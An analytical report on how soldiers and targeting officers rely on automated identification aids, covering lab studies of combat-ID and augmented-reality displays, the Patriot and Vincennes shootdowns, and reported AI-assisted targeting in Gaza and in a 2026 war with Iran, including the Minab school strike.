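The perfect aid eliminated friendly fire, and the imperfect one more than halved it. Neither measurably reduced combat effectiveness. Soldiers failed to engage 13 percent of enemies without an aid, 12 percent with the imperfect one and 9 percent with the perfect one, and these differences could be due to chance. Pressing the switch took 1.9 seconds on average, but soldiers with an aid fired their first shot at an enemy after 3.3 seconds, compared with 3.4 seconds without one, apparently because they decided faster once they had the aid's response.

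In Kogler's scenarios with the imperfect aid, the aid labeled 108 friends "friend" and 72 "unknown", and the soldiers fired on 38 friends altogether. No soldier fired on more than two friends in any one scenario, so all 38 were probably among the 72. If so, soldiers fired on 53 percent of the friends labeled "unknown", compared with 46 percent of all friends when they had no aid. On these assumptions, they fired on about 50 fewer of the friends the aid recognized, and about five more of those it missed, than they would have without it. With only 12 soldiers, the increase could easily be chance.

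With the darkest goggles, soldiers fired on about 71 percent of the friends who did not reply and on 68 percent of friends when they had no aid, so poor light could account for nearly all of this friendly fire. When the twelve soldiers' results are pooled, sensitivity without an aid falls from about 1.7 with the clearest goggles to about 0.6 with the darkest. Kogler blamed some of the friendly fire on soldiers relying too much on the aid, and they did report relying on it more than on their eyes with the darkest goggles.

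The range had no civilians on it, so with the perfect aid "unknown" could only mean "enemy". A soldier could get every decision right by firing at every target marked "unknown". In a village, a soldier following the same rule would shoot civilians.

### Telling shooters what "unknown" means

Before pressing the switch, a soldier on Kogler's range knew only that ten of the fifteen targets in each scenario were enemies, so the odds that a target was an enemy were two to one. With the imperfect aid, twelve targets stayed silent and ten of them were enemies, so silence raised the odds to five to one. For a shooter with a sensitivity of 1.5, that would justify lowering the criterion by about 0.6. But to make this adjustment, the shooter must know or guess how often friends fail to reply.

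Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested whether it helps to tell people how reliable an aid's "unknown" response is. Participants in a simulator used a rifle aid that sometimes returned "unknown" for friends, and the researchers measured reliance by how much participants changed their criterion for shooting. Participants who were told how reliable "unknown" was relied on it more appropriately than those who had to work it out.

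Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarized three experiments on aid reliability from a wider combat identification programme at Canada's defence research agency. In these experiments, people's trust in an aid did not necessarily match its reliability, but their use of it followed their trust. If so, an inaccurate belief about the "unknown" label will directly affect the decision to shoot. The third experiment tested ways of displaying reliability, which matters for the design of headsets and gun sights.

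### A map that is ten seconds old

Another way to help soldiers is force tracking, which collects the positions of friendly units, usually from satellite navigation receivers, and plots them on a map. The soldier has to match the person in the rifle sight to a dot on that map, because force tracking does not identify the person.

Bryant and Smith compared the two kinds of aid in a modified commercial shooting game. Their 24 participants, staff and students rather than infantry, guarded a checkpoint. Friends and enemies differed in uniform, weapon, walk and whether they were aiming a rifle. Each participant played under three conditions: with no aid, with an interrogator on the rifle, and with a handheld tracking map. With either aid, participants shot a larger share of enemies and a smaller share of friends than with no aid. The two aids did not differ significantly on either measure.

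The criterion did differ. Participants were reluctant to shoot without an aid and roughly neutral with the interrogator, but they leaned towards shooting with the map. Perhaps a figure with no dot beside it looked like an enemy. These tendencies depend on the instructions, though. In pilot studies, people were so afraid of hitting friends that the researchers added a story in which the enemies were on their way to attack an orphanage.

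In a second experiment, with another 24 people, the researchers delayed the map by ten seconds. A soldier walking briskly covers about 14 metres in that time, so a friend could appear in the sight with his dot well behind him. Participants still shot more than 90 percent of enemies, but they shot significantly more friends than with an up-to-date map. Their criterion moved strongly towards shooting, while their sensitivity did not change significantly.

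Warning participants about the delay made no difference, even though the warned round always came second, when practice should, if anything, have helped. Telling people that information is old may be less useful than telling them how often "unknown" means "enemy", because the warning doesn't tell them how to correct for the delay. The ten-second delay was also short for the time. Bryant and Smith cite typical delays of several minutes in real tracking systems.

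### When friends look like enemies

Soldiers adjust their criterion for shooting to people's appearance as well as to machines, but the evidence on appearance is weaker than it first seems. In *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments* (Bryant and Smith, 2009), participants played ten rounds of the same kind of game, each with ten friends and ten enemies. In eight of the rounds, two figures on one side each had one feature that normally belonged to the other side, such as a friend with an AK-47 or an enemy in Canadian camouflage.

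Neither sensitivity nor the share of friends whom participants shot changed significantly, and that share stayed between 15 and 25 percent. The researchers concluded that participants had shifted their criterion instead, becoming more cautious when friends had enemy features and slightly more willing to fire when enemies had friendly ones.

However, no round differed significantly from the opening one in criterion, and only two differed from the closing one. In one of those two, friends had the odd feature and participants became less cautious about firing. The researchers called the effects very small. The more striking result may be that participants still shot about one friend in five, even though they had just learned four reliable differences between friend and enemy.

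### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On March 23, 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams.

The battery's display classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as the battery's own. The battery queried the aircraft's identity and received no reply. The crew believed a missile was coming at them, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

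A British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for recognizing an anti-radiation missile were based on the many such missiles in the world, not on those Iraq was likely to have, and that the Tornado's flight path met them. The board thought the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. It also found that some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the air traffic. Their training had focused on reacting quickly to generic threats and had not taught them to spot false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

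The crew therefore had two pieces of evidence, a positive label and a failure to reply. A missile never replies, but neither does an aircraft with a broken transponder, so the lack of a reply helped to rule out a friend only to the extent that friendly transponders were reliable.

On April 2, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the display showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready" so that the unit could respond, but did not order anyone to fire. The system was in automatic mode, and it launched. She believed that firing still required her decision, which would have put her "in the loop", but she was "on the loop", able only to supervise the system and intervene.

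The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The Patriot's designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, and operators had learned to trust its software. The board found that identification equipment had performed poorly, and it recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

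When so many aircraft overhead are friendly, even excellent software will mislabel some of them. If it misclassified only one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms over those 41,000 sorties. A missile label would then have been correct about nine times out of 13. Those odds may be enough to justify firing for a crew that expects to die if it hesitates, so the remedy had to include better identification and communications as well as more sceptical operators.

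### The Vincennes in 1988

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles at the airliner. All 290 people on board died.

The crew had marked the aircraft as "unknown, assumed enemy". The airliner's transponder answered the ship's signal with a civilian code, but an operator also reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Others then reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and picking up speed. The captain, Will Rogers, believed that an F-14 was attacking.

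Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's inquiry, compared these reports with the data the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded. The airliner had climbed steadily throughout. The military code that the crew attributed to it had probably come from a different aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator had selected the airliner on his screen but had not moved the zone in which the interrogator listened for replies, so the zone still covered the airport.

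Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed. He blamed stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data. He used the phrase "scenario fulfillment" to describe how crew members fitted the evidence to the attack they expected. One crew member had checked a list of airline flights and missed Flight 655, which had left late.

Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of people rejecting a machine's correct identification. The inquiry supports this only in part. The crew did override correct altitude readings, but Aegis had given them numbers and codes, not an identification of the plane as civilian. Most of this data fitted an airliner, but the crew concluded from it that the plane was an F-14. A crew more inclined to trust machines might have paid more attention to the altitude, or might have given even more weight to the military code.

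This crew also drew the wrong conclusion when the aircraft did not answer the ship's repeated warnings. Some warnings went out on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive, and others on a distress frequency that its pilots may not have been monitoring while they talked to air traffic controllers.

The crew also had a recent reason to fear holding fire. In May 1987, the crew of the frigate USS Stark, in the same gulf, did not shoot at an approaching Iraqi jet, and the jet's missiles killed 37 of them. A captain who remembered the Stark would give more weight to the harm of sparing an attacker, which lowers the criterion for shooting. If the criterion is low enough, one misattributed code could lead the captain to fire.

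## How should a headset or gun sight show a label that may be wrong?

Researchers have not found a display that makes wrong labels harmless, but some designs look safer than others. When people search a scene, software that marks the wrong things seems to cause more harm than software that leaves targets unmarked. Labels need the most caution at long range, where soldiers seem to rely on them most even though they are hardest to check.

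The Patriot and Vincennes crews read labels on consoles and could not see the aircraft, but a soldier on foot can often see the person being labelled. Augmented reality lays computer graphics over the soldier's view, either on a transparent visor or on the camera image in a sight. It can place the label directly on that person, so the soldier no longer has to match a dot on a map to a figure in the street. But the soldier now has to weigh the label against what they see, and the label may cover part of that view. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, warned that a mark drawn over an object could hide details a scout needs to tell friend from foe, such as which way the object is facing.

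### Finding the tank and missing the bomb

A mark also draws attention away from everything unmarked, an effect called attention capture. Yeh and colleagues measured this by having 16 people, half of them military, search for tanks, soldiers and land mines in hilly terrain projected on three walls around them. An arrow pointed to every tank and half of the mines, and a frame then confirmed the target, but nothing marked the soldiers.

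Occasionally a nuclear device appeared close to a tank or a soldier. The researchers had told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else, and had made it stand out more than the other targets. Participants found it 72 percent of the time when it was near an unmarked soldier, but only 53 percent of the time when it was near a marked tank. Participants did find marked mines much faster than unmarked ones, but about equally often.

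Attention capture may not explain the whole gap. Participants found marked tanks sooner than unmarked soldiers, and the walls went dark once they reported a target, so they had less time to come across the device when the target was a marked tank. For a soldier on patrol, the result would be similar either way, because ending the search early also leaves the other threat unseen. Radiologists using software that marks possible tumours also sometimes stop looking too soon.

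Yeh and Wickens (2001), in *Display signaling in augmented reality*, repeated the test with 16 military personnel who flew a simulated drone and searched for camouflaged targets. The marks were correct either 100 or 75 percent of the time. Participants again found marked targets more easily but overlooked unexpected ones. Both effects were smaller when the marks were less reliable. This suggests that a more reliable classifier may help soldiers find the targets it marks but make them more likely to miss a threat it was never built to recognize.

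### An arrow or a picture

The most useful mark can also be the most dangerous when it is wrong. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023), Warden, Wickens and colleagues had 56 students wear a Microsoft HoloLens 2 headset and search a room for one of 48 objects built from toy blocks. Each student studied a picture of the target for five seconds before searching. The headset then gave no help, showed an arrow pointing to the target, highlighted the target on a small map, or kept the picture in view.

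For half of the students, the help was wrong in 17 percent of trials. In those trials, a lookalike replaced the target, and the correct response was to report that the target was absent.

| Help from the headset | Correct when the help was right | Correct when the help was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% |
| Picture | 80% | 43% |

Without help, students were correct about 65 percent of the time. The small map produced nearly the same results as the arrow when it was wrong. The picture made students slower than having no help, apparently because they carefully compared each candidate with it, which probably also explains why they caught more of the errors.

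If every mistake counted the same, the arrow would still be slightly better overall. At the experiment's error rate, students would be right about 76 percent of the time with the arrow and 74 percent with the picture. The picture would be better only if the help were right less than about 77 percent of the time, assuming students still trusted it as much. But a commander who thinks shooting a friend is much worse than losing a few seconds might prefer the picture anyway. A gun sight could do the same by showing a reference image of an enemy uniform beside the person in view.

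Toy blocks are very different from combat, but Warden and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which soldiers used cues that were 85 percent reliable. An arrow in a headset helped the soldiers more than a hand-held display did when the cue was right, but also misled them more when the cue pointed to something harmless.

Soldiers can avoid being misled by a misplaced mark if they have time and clear evidence. In *Simulating Augmented Reality Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Target Acquisition Tasks* (Graybeal, Nguyen and Du Bosq, 2019), 18 US Army soldiers used a simulated infrared camera to find the one person in a row who was holding a rifle. The software placed its mark over the right person or between one and four degrees to one side. The soldiers had up to 90 seconds and could zoom in.

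At the longest range, a mark that was four degrees off still saved participants 23 seconds on average compared with no mark, and a mark one degree off saved 31 seconds. When they designated someone, they chose the right person more than 99 percent of the time at every range. They used the mark to find roughly where to look, then identified the right person by the rifle. Soldiers in combat may have neither 90 seconds nor such an unambiguous clue.

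### False marks and missing marks

Engineers can set recognition software to mark fewer objects, so that it misses some targets, or more objects, so that it marks some things that are not targets. Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, compared these two kinds of error in research partly funded by the US Army. Their 140 participants, who were students and online workers, clicked on every tank they could find in pictures of grassland. The software failed to mark some tanks for one group, while for the other it marked every tank but also put tank icons over some houses. Its reliability varied from 25 to 100 percent.

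False marks, even when fairly rare, made people worse at finding tanks than they were with no marks at all, but missing marks never did. Overall, people who saw false marks were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as people who faced missing marks, and twice as likely to click on something that was not a tank. They also spent less time on each picture as false marks increased, while the other group searched longer as more marks went missing. False marks increased both kinds of error more when targets were distant.

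The study's design may explain part of the difference. Each set of pictures contained a combined 36 tanks and marked houses. With the least reliable software, the group with missing marks therefore had 36 tanks to find, while the group with false marks had only nine. People tend to overlook things that appear rarely, so some of the extra misses may have been due to the rarity of the tanks rather than to the marks.

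The two groups trusted the software about equally, which suggests that people did not notice how much the false marks hurt their performance. This matters because some sensors under development let soldiers adjust how readily the software marks a target. A soldier who is afraid of missing an enemy would probably set it to mark targets more readily. Monfort and colleagues recommend limiting such adjustments or training soldiers in their effects. They also found no single level of reliability at which marks begin to help, because that level depended on the range, the type of error and the measure of success.

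Accurate marks can cause false alarms too. Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) studied 12 expert analysts of radar images and found that more reliable marks led them to report more real targets and more false ones. In signal detection terms, the analysts' criterion had shifted, so they were more willing to report a target, but there was apparently no change in their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell real targets from false ones.

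### Telling soldiers about the software's bias

Even without a label, a box around a person can be evidence of whether that person is a friend or an enemy. Suppose software puts a box around 80 percent of the enemies in view and 40 percent of the friends, because its makers trained it mostly on enemy uniforms. If friends and enemies are equally common, two thirds of the people with boxes are enemies, compared with a quarter of the people without them. A soldier who knows about the bias can learn something from both the presence and the absence of a box.

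In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, Canadian researchers Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017) had 28 soldiers detect and identify human targets by day and by night in a simulator that surrounded them with screens. Software marked the targets it detected. Depending on the condition, it was more likely to detect enemies, more likely to detect friends, or equally likely to detect both. The marks helped soldiers detect targets, especially at night, and soldiers were better at telling friend from enemy among marked targets than among unmarked ones. The software's bias also affected how readily they called a target an enemy, though by less than would have been ideal.

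Hollands told Motherboard about related work in which participants looked through the sight of a modified rifle and saw yellow boxes around some targets. Those who knew about the software's bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. Motherboard concluded that knowing about the bias helped soldiers shoot better. Hollands's statement does not establish this, because following a bias more closely helps only if the bias is informative and the soldier gives it the right weight.

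Greg Jamieson, Hollands's colleague, argued that engineers might do better to explain to soldiers how reliable the software is than to try to make it perfect. The Canadian rifle-aid experiment on "unknown" responses gives this argument some support. However, soldiers would also have to allow for how common enemies are where they are fighting, as they do with an "unknown" reply.

### Boxes, glows, bars and dots

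US Army researchers have tested different forms of the mark in virtual reality. In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (Gardony and colleagues, 2022), 40 male soldiers guarded a checkpoint. A figure in uniform walked towards them among civilians, and they had to shoot him or let him pass. His camouflage ranged from clearly friendly or clearly enemy to an almost even blend of the two patterns. The soldiers also had to report a civilian who appeared in a nearby window.

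Each soldier did the task with no marks, with yellow boxes and with a soft yellow glow. The marks did not distinguish friends from enemies, and the software also marked about a third of the civilians by mistake. Neither kind of mark notably changed how often soldiers confused friends with enemies. They made errors on 7 percent of the clearest uniforms and 50 percent of the most ambiguous ones. The glow frustrated them more than having no marks did, and several said it hurt their eyes, perhaps because it flickered.

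The soldiers also noticed the civilian in the window about as well with marks as without. This is weak evidence against attention capture because the soldiers expected to see him. He appeared in most trials, in one of only four places, and kept moving, whereas the nuclear device in the earlier experiment was rare and unexpected.

In a second experiment, *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) added an estimate of whether the approaching figure was an enemy. Some displays had only the box, while others also had a bar or a row of ten dots that filled up as the estimated threat rose. The estimate changed up to ten times a second and became more accurate and steadier as the figure came closer. The analysis included 29 soldiers.

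The researchers had predicted that the estimates would make soldiers more accurate and that the dots would work best. Over the whole experiment, they found little evidence that the estimates changed the error rate. A difference did appear when the uniform was clear but the figure started at 75 metres instead of 50. The table gives the share of soldiers' answers that were wrong for the clearest uniforms.

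| Display | "Enemy" answers, near | "Enemy" answers, far | "Friend" answers, near | "Friend" answers, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box only | 10% | 18% | 34% | 38% |
| Box and bar | 10% | 39% | 27% | 39% |
| Box and dots | 5% | 33% | 28% | 37% |

When the display showed only a box, soldiers were cautious about calling someone an enemy and were usually right when they did. When it also showed an estimate, they lost this caution with distant figures, and a third or more of the people they called enemies were friends. Gardony and colleagues interpret this as soldiers trusting the software more when they could not see well, which would mean they relied on it most when it was least accurate.

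The numbers are uncertain. The published range for the bar's 39 percent runs from 1 to 22 percent, so at least one of these figures must be a misprint. The ranges for the box and the dots overlap. The researchers inferred trust from the soldiers' answers rather than measuring it directly.

The two experiments suggest that haste affects errors more than the form of the mark does. In the second experiment, the researchers encouraged quick decisions by awarding points and occasionally letting an enemy shoot first. Average response time fell from 15.7 seconds to 3.3, and errors on the clearest uniforms rose from 7 percent to 27 percent, even though the far starting point was closer than in the first experiment. Other details also changed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

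### What to show, and when

These results give designers little reason to choose a glow over a box, although the mark should not cover the uniform, hands or weapon. They also give little support for adding a confidence score, which would be accurate only where enemies are about as common as the software assumes.

The choice between "enemy" and "unknown" is harder, and none of these experiments compared the two words. The harm done by false marks is a reason for software not to label someone an enemy on doubtful evidence. But leaving that person unmarked could also be dangerous, because people may take a missing mark as a sign of an enemy, as they may have done with the tracking map. With a visible "unknown", the soldier would at least know that the software had detected someone it could not identify, but this would work only if soldiers did not learn to read the label as "enemy".

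Another option is to withhold the label until the user has made a judgment. The label could not influence that first judgment, so agreement between the two would be better evidence, and a log could record when they differed. It would not stop people from deferring to the label afterward. Holbrook's participants answered before they heard from the robot, and still changed their answers in most disagreements. The extra step also takes time, so it may be more practical for an officer reviewing a planned strike than for a soldier facing a rifle.

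A display may need different rules for showing where a person is and for showing who the person is. Marks that showed only location helped Graybeal's soldiers most at long range. Gardony's soldiers, whose display also identified the person, seem to have been misled most at long range. A headset could therefore mark a distant figure at once and give an identity only when the figure is close enough for the soldier to check it. Monfort and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, that software that is not reliable enough at a distance should mark only nearer targets and leave the soldier to search for the rest.

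### What armies are buying

The US Army's main attempt to give infantry such a display is the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, or IVAS. Microsoft based it on HoloLens, the headset that Warden's students wore. IVAS combines night vision and thermal imaging with maps and teammates' positions. In 2021 the Army signed a production agreement worth up to about $22 billion over ten years.

After a 2022 operational test of the headset's first version, the Pentagon's testing office reported that most soldiers had symptoms such as headaches, eyestrain or nausea. Soldiers hit fewer targets and engaged them more slowly than with their existing equipment, and their complaints included difficulty telling friend from foe. Microsoft then redesigned the headset. The test covered the headset as a whole, including its weight and its picture in low light, so it cannot show how a wrong label affects a soldier's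 decision.

In February 2025 Microsoft and Anduril, an American weapons company, announced that Anduril would take over the IVAS programme. In September 2025 the Army gave prototype contracts for the successor to IVAS, Soldier Borne Mission Command, to Anduril and a smaller company, Rivet. A month later Anduril presented EagleEye, a family of helmets, visors and glasses that runs on its Lattice software. Anduril says that EagleEye shows teammates' positions and drone video, and warns the wearer of threats. The company planned to deliver about 100 sets to the Army in the second quarter of 2026. These claims and plans come from the manufacturer, so they carry less weight than the unfavourable test of IVAS, which came from an office that does not sell headsets.

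Simpler devices avoid part of the problem because they don't identify people. The U.S. Army's ENVG-B night-vision goggles can draw bright outlines around warm objects, which makes a person easier to see but doesn't show whose side the person is on. The SMASH gun sight, from the Israeli company Smart Shooter, tracks a target that the soldier has selected and times the shot to hit it. The American and British armies have bought versions to shoot down small drones. If used against people, such a sight would leave identification to the soldier, and a soldier who selected the wrong person would be more likely to hit that person.

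## What has human review amounted to in recent wars?

In some recent attacks, human review seems to have meant looking at a name for a few seconds, and in a few reported cases nobody reviewed the specific target at all. These accounts are well known, but the evidence for them is limited. The evidence on Gaza comes mostly from anonymous officers. The evidence on Iran comes from officials describing an inquiry that the Pentagon has not published, and the evidence on Ukraine comes from a drone developer and people who examined wreckage.

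### Gaza: twenty seconds for a name

After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, the Israeli army used software to find people and buildings to bomb. The program that marked people was called Lavender. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, described it from interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The sister magazines +972 and Local Call published the account and shared it with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024).

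Lavender searched surveillance data, including phone records, for patterns that the army associated with members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. +972 Magazine reported that in the first weeks of the war, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and the army relied on it almost completely. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when a marked person came home, often to his family, according to The Conversation.

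The army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check thoroughly why the software had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. In the extract in Longreads (2024), one source says that officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. An op-ed in Formosa Deportiva quotes an officer who did this dozens of times a day and saw himself as no more than "a stamp of approval".

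Lack of time can't fully explain such short checks. Even 90 targets at 20 seconds each take only half an hour, so the officer had time to look longer unless other duties filled his shift. He also had permission to keep the checks short, and he thought they added nothing.

According to the same reporting, about 10 percent of the people marked did not belong to a military wing. Abraham's sources said that the army got this figure by checking several hundred names by hand. If it held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Confirming that a target was male could not catch most of these errors. Because the officers assumed that all fighters were men, the check would catch a woman marked in error, but it would pass any man whose phone habits happened to resemble a militant's. Even if half of the 3,700 had been women, 1,850 men would have stayed on the list.

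A more serious check, at half an hour per name, would have taken 18,500 hours for 37,000 names, or about 11 weeks for 20 analysts working 12 hours every day. An army that wants to bomb targets as fast as its software identifies them has to hire many more analysts or accept less checking.

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommended buildings and facilities as targets. According to The Conversation, +972 had reported in 2023 that the system generated targets "almost automatically", and a former intelligence officer had called it "a mass assassination factory". The Israeli military described the system's goal as a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the identification a person makes. A complete match is meaningful only if the person works independently, since someone who always defers to the machine would also match it completely. Little is known about how long people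 spent reviewing the Gospel's recommendations, so we can't assume that the 20-second figure for Lavender applies.

The Israeli military disputes the officers' account. It says the software's output is only advisory and humans make the key decisions, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported. It also says its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful. Both sides could be partly right, because units can skip a required check, and the officers were mainly describing the first weeks of the war. Six people's accounts are too many to dismiss easily, but they don't show how typical the 20 seconds were. The military's records might show that if it released them.

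What the officers described also seems to clash with the Israeli experiments in which military personnel were warier of a targeting system than of human colleagues. Unlike the officers, nobody in the experiments had sweeping approval from above to adopt the system's answers. The mood after October 7 may be another difference. A soldier quoted in Formosa Deportiva trusted a statistical mechanism more than a comrade who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." If others felt the same, handing the judgment to Lavender was enough to increase psychological distance, regardless of what the screens showed or how near the target was.

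### Iran: a thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. American planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines more than 150 data sources into one picture for commanders. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. According to a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, acknowledged using "a variety of advanced AI tools" and insisted that humans gave the approval.

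Accounts differ on what Claude, Anthropic's language model, did inside Maven. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Maven, running Claude, helped generate and prioritize targets. A source close to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon, told Channel 4 News that the military was using Claude extensively in Iran but Claude did not draw up target lists. Both accounts can be true only if other parts of Maven produced the lists and Claude helped prioritize them.

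Central Command claimed that its forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. That averages about 86 seconds per target. A person would have had only that long to decide on each target if one person reviewed them all during those 24 hours, though critics often treat the figure as the actual decision time. The average time available for each target is the number of people reviewing at once, multiplied by the minutes they work and divided by the number of targets.

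| Who reviews 1,000 targets, and when | Time per target |
|---|---|
| One reviewer, within 24 hours | 1.4 minutes |
| 20 reviewers in two 12-hour shifts, so ten at once | 14 minutes |
| 20 reviewers at once, within 24 hours | 29 minutes |
| 20 reviewers working five 12-hour days before the attack | 72 minutes |

Nobody can say whether the review was hasty without knowing how many people did it and how long they had. Much of it must have taken place before the first missile flew, because planners had prepared a list for the first day. This explains less as a war goes on. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel together claimed 4,000 targets in the first four days, and planners are less likely to have examined the later ones in peacetime.

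Extra analysts also don't give more time to a commander who has to approve every target personally within the 24 hours. That commander still has 86 seconds for each, whether 20 analysts or 200 have checked the list first. A target can include several buildings, and a reviewer who has 29 minutes for a compound of ten has less than three minutes for each building.

Officials have given figures for only one group of reviewers. After the Kabul strike of 2021, the Pentagon built up teams meant to reduce civilian harm by mapping who lives and works near a target and suggesting less dangerous ways to attack it. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of these teams and that Central Command's shrank from ten people to one. Working around the clock,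 ten people could have spent about 14 minutes on each of 1,000 targets in one day, while one person could have spent about 1.4 minutes on each.

The same officials said that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. That work includes assessing how each target fits the aims of the operation. They did not say how long reviewers then spent on each target.

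### The school in Minab

Two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. The school was on the same block as buildings used by the Revolutionary Guard's navy, and had once been part of the same compound. Just Security considers the navy's buildings a lawful target.

By about 2017, new walls and entrances separated the school from the base. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 show brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. An American analyst noticed changes to the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility in 2026.

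The people who approved the target therefore had a wrong entry in front of them. Targeting officials also used satellite imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school, according to a New York Times report cited in The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial pictures from 2018, so either the imagery was somewhat older than that or nobody recognized what was in it. Reviewers might have learned more from a brief look at a recent picture than from a long study of the old file.

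Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that the site went into Maven with its classification uncorrected and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, however, the company added functions to Maven that look for reasons to disqualify a target, and these have reportedly already caught some anomalies.

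If the officials are right, this was an omission error, in which people took the lack of a warning as a sign that the file was sound, though the software may never have checked for the problem.

The civilian harm team did not review the site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. The officials did not know whether a review would have raised doubts about Minab. A team that maps the civilians around a target would at least have had reason to look at newer pictures.

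### Whether AI contributed to the strike

The published evidence suggests that the school was hit because people failed to update a database years before the war. Nobody has publicly shown that AI mistook it for a military site. In March, former officers and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. According to Military Times, they pointed to stale data that people had curated and fed into Maven. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that it was almost certainly a strike on given coordinates, though he had no inside knowledge of the case.

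More recently, officials closer to the inquiry have said that overreliance on Maven was one of several causes, together with outdated intelligence, a compressed schedule and the cuts. This is consistent with the March accounts, since a person can enter the wrong classification and colleagues can then fail to question it because they trust the software that displays it. But the officials are anonymous and the Pentagon hasn't released the investigators' report, so outsiders can't check how the investigators reached this conclusion, or whether the same people would have caught the error without Maven.

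Records may not settle such questions. Hehir, who campaigns for binding rules on autonomous weapons, writes that when journalists or campaigners asked about strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it was impossible to determine whether AI had been used. If an armed force doesn't record what software contributed to a target, no later inquiry can measure how much people deferred to the software.

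Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing on September 16, 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI helps to make. This was an opinion about such systems in general, not a finding about Minab, so the hearing did not fill the gap.

United Nations investigators concluded that month that American forces had not taken every feasible step before the strike to check whether the school was a military target, and that this lapse "went beyond negligence", according to the Los Angeles Times. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reported that the investigators found reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime. Their judgment, like the one in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) six months earlier, concerns the legal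 duty of precaution, which an attacker can breach with or without AI.

A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the Pentagon had evidence almost immediately that the military had struck a school. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, the Pentagon's investigation had been nearly complete for months by October. Advisers to Hegseth told staff that month that they intended to hold the report until after the November 3 elections. Officially, the investigation was still under way. Members of Congress have proposed a rule that would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of completing it.

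### How many people died in Minab

The highest death tolls are the earliest. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reported that Iran's ambassador to the United Nations spoke of at least 175 dead, and Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, gave the same number. An NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026) put the toll at 165 or more civilians. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* noted that Iranian officials' claims ranged from 168 to 180. It also quoted an Iranian-American journalist who doubted the numbers, because nobody outside the regime had confirmed them and because some residents spoke of 65 dead boys at what she understood to be a girls' school.

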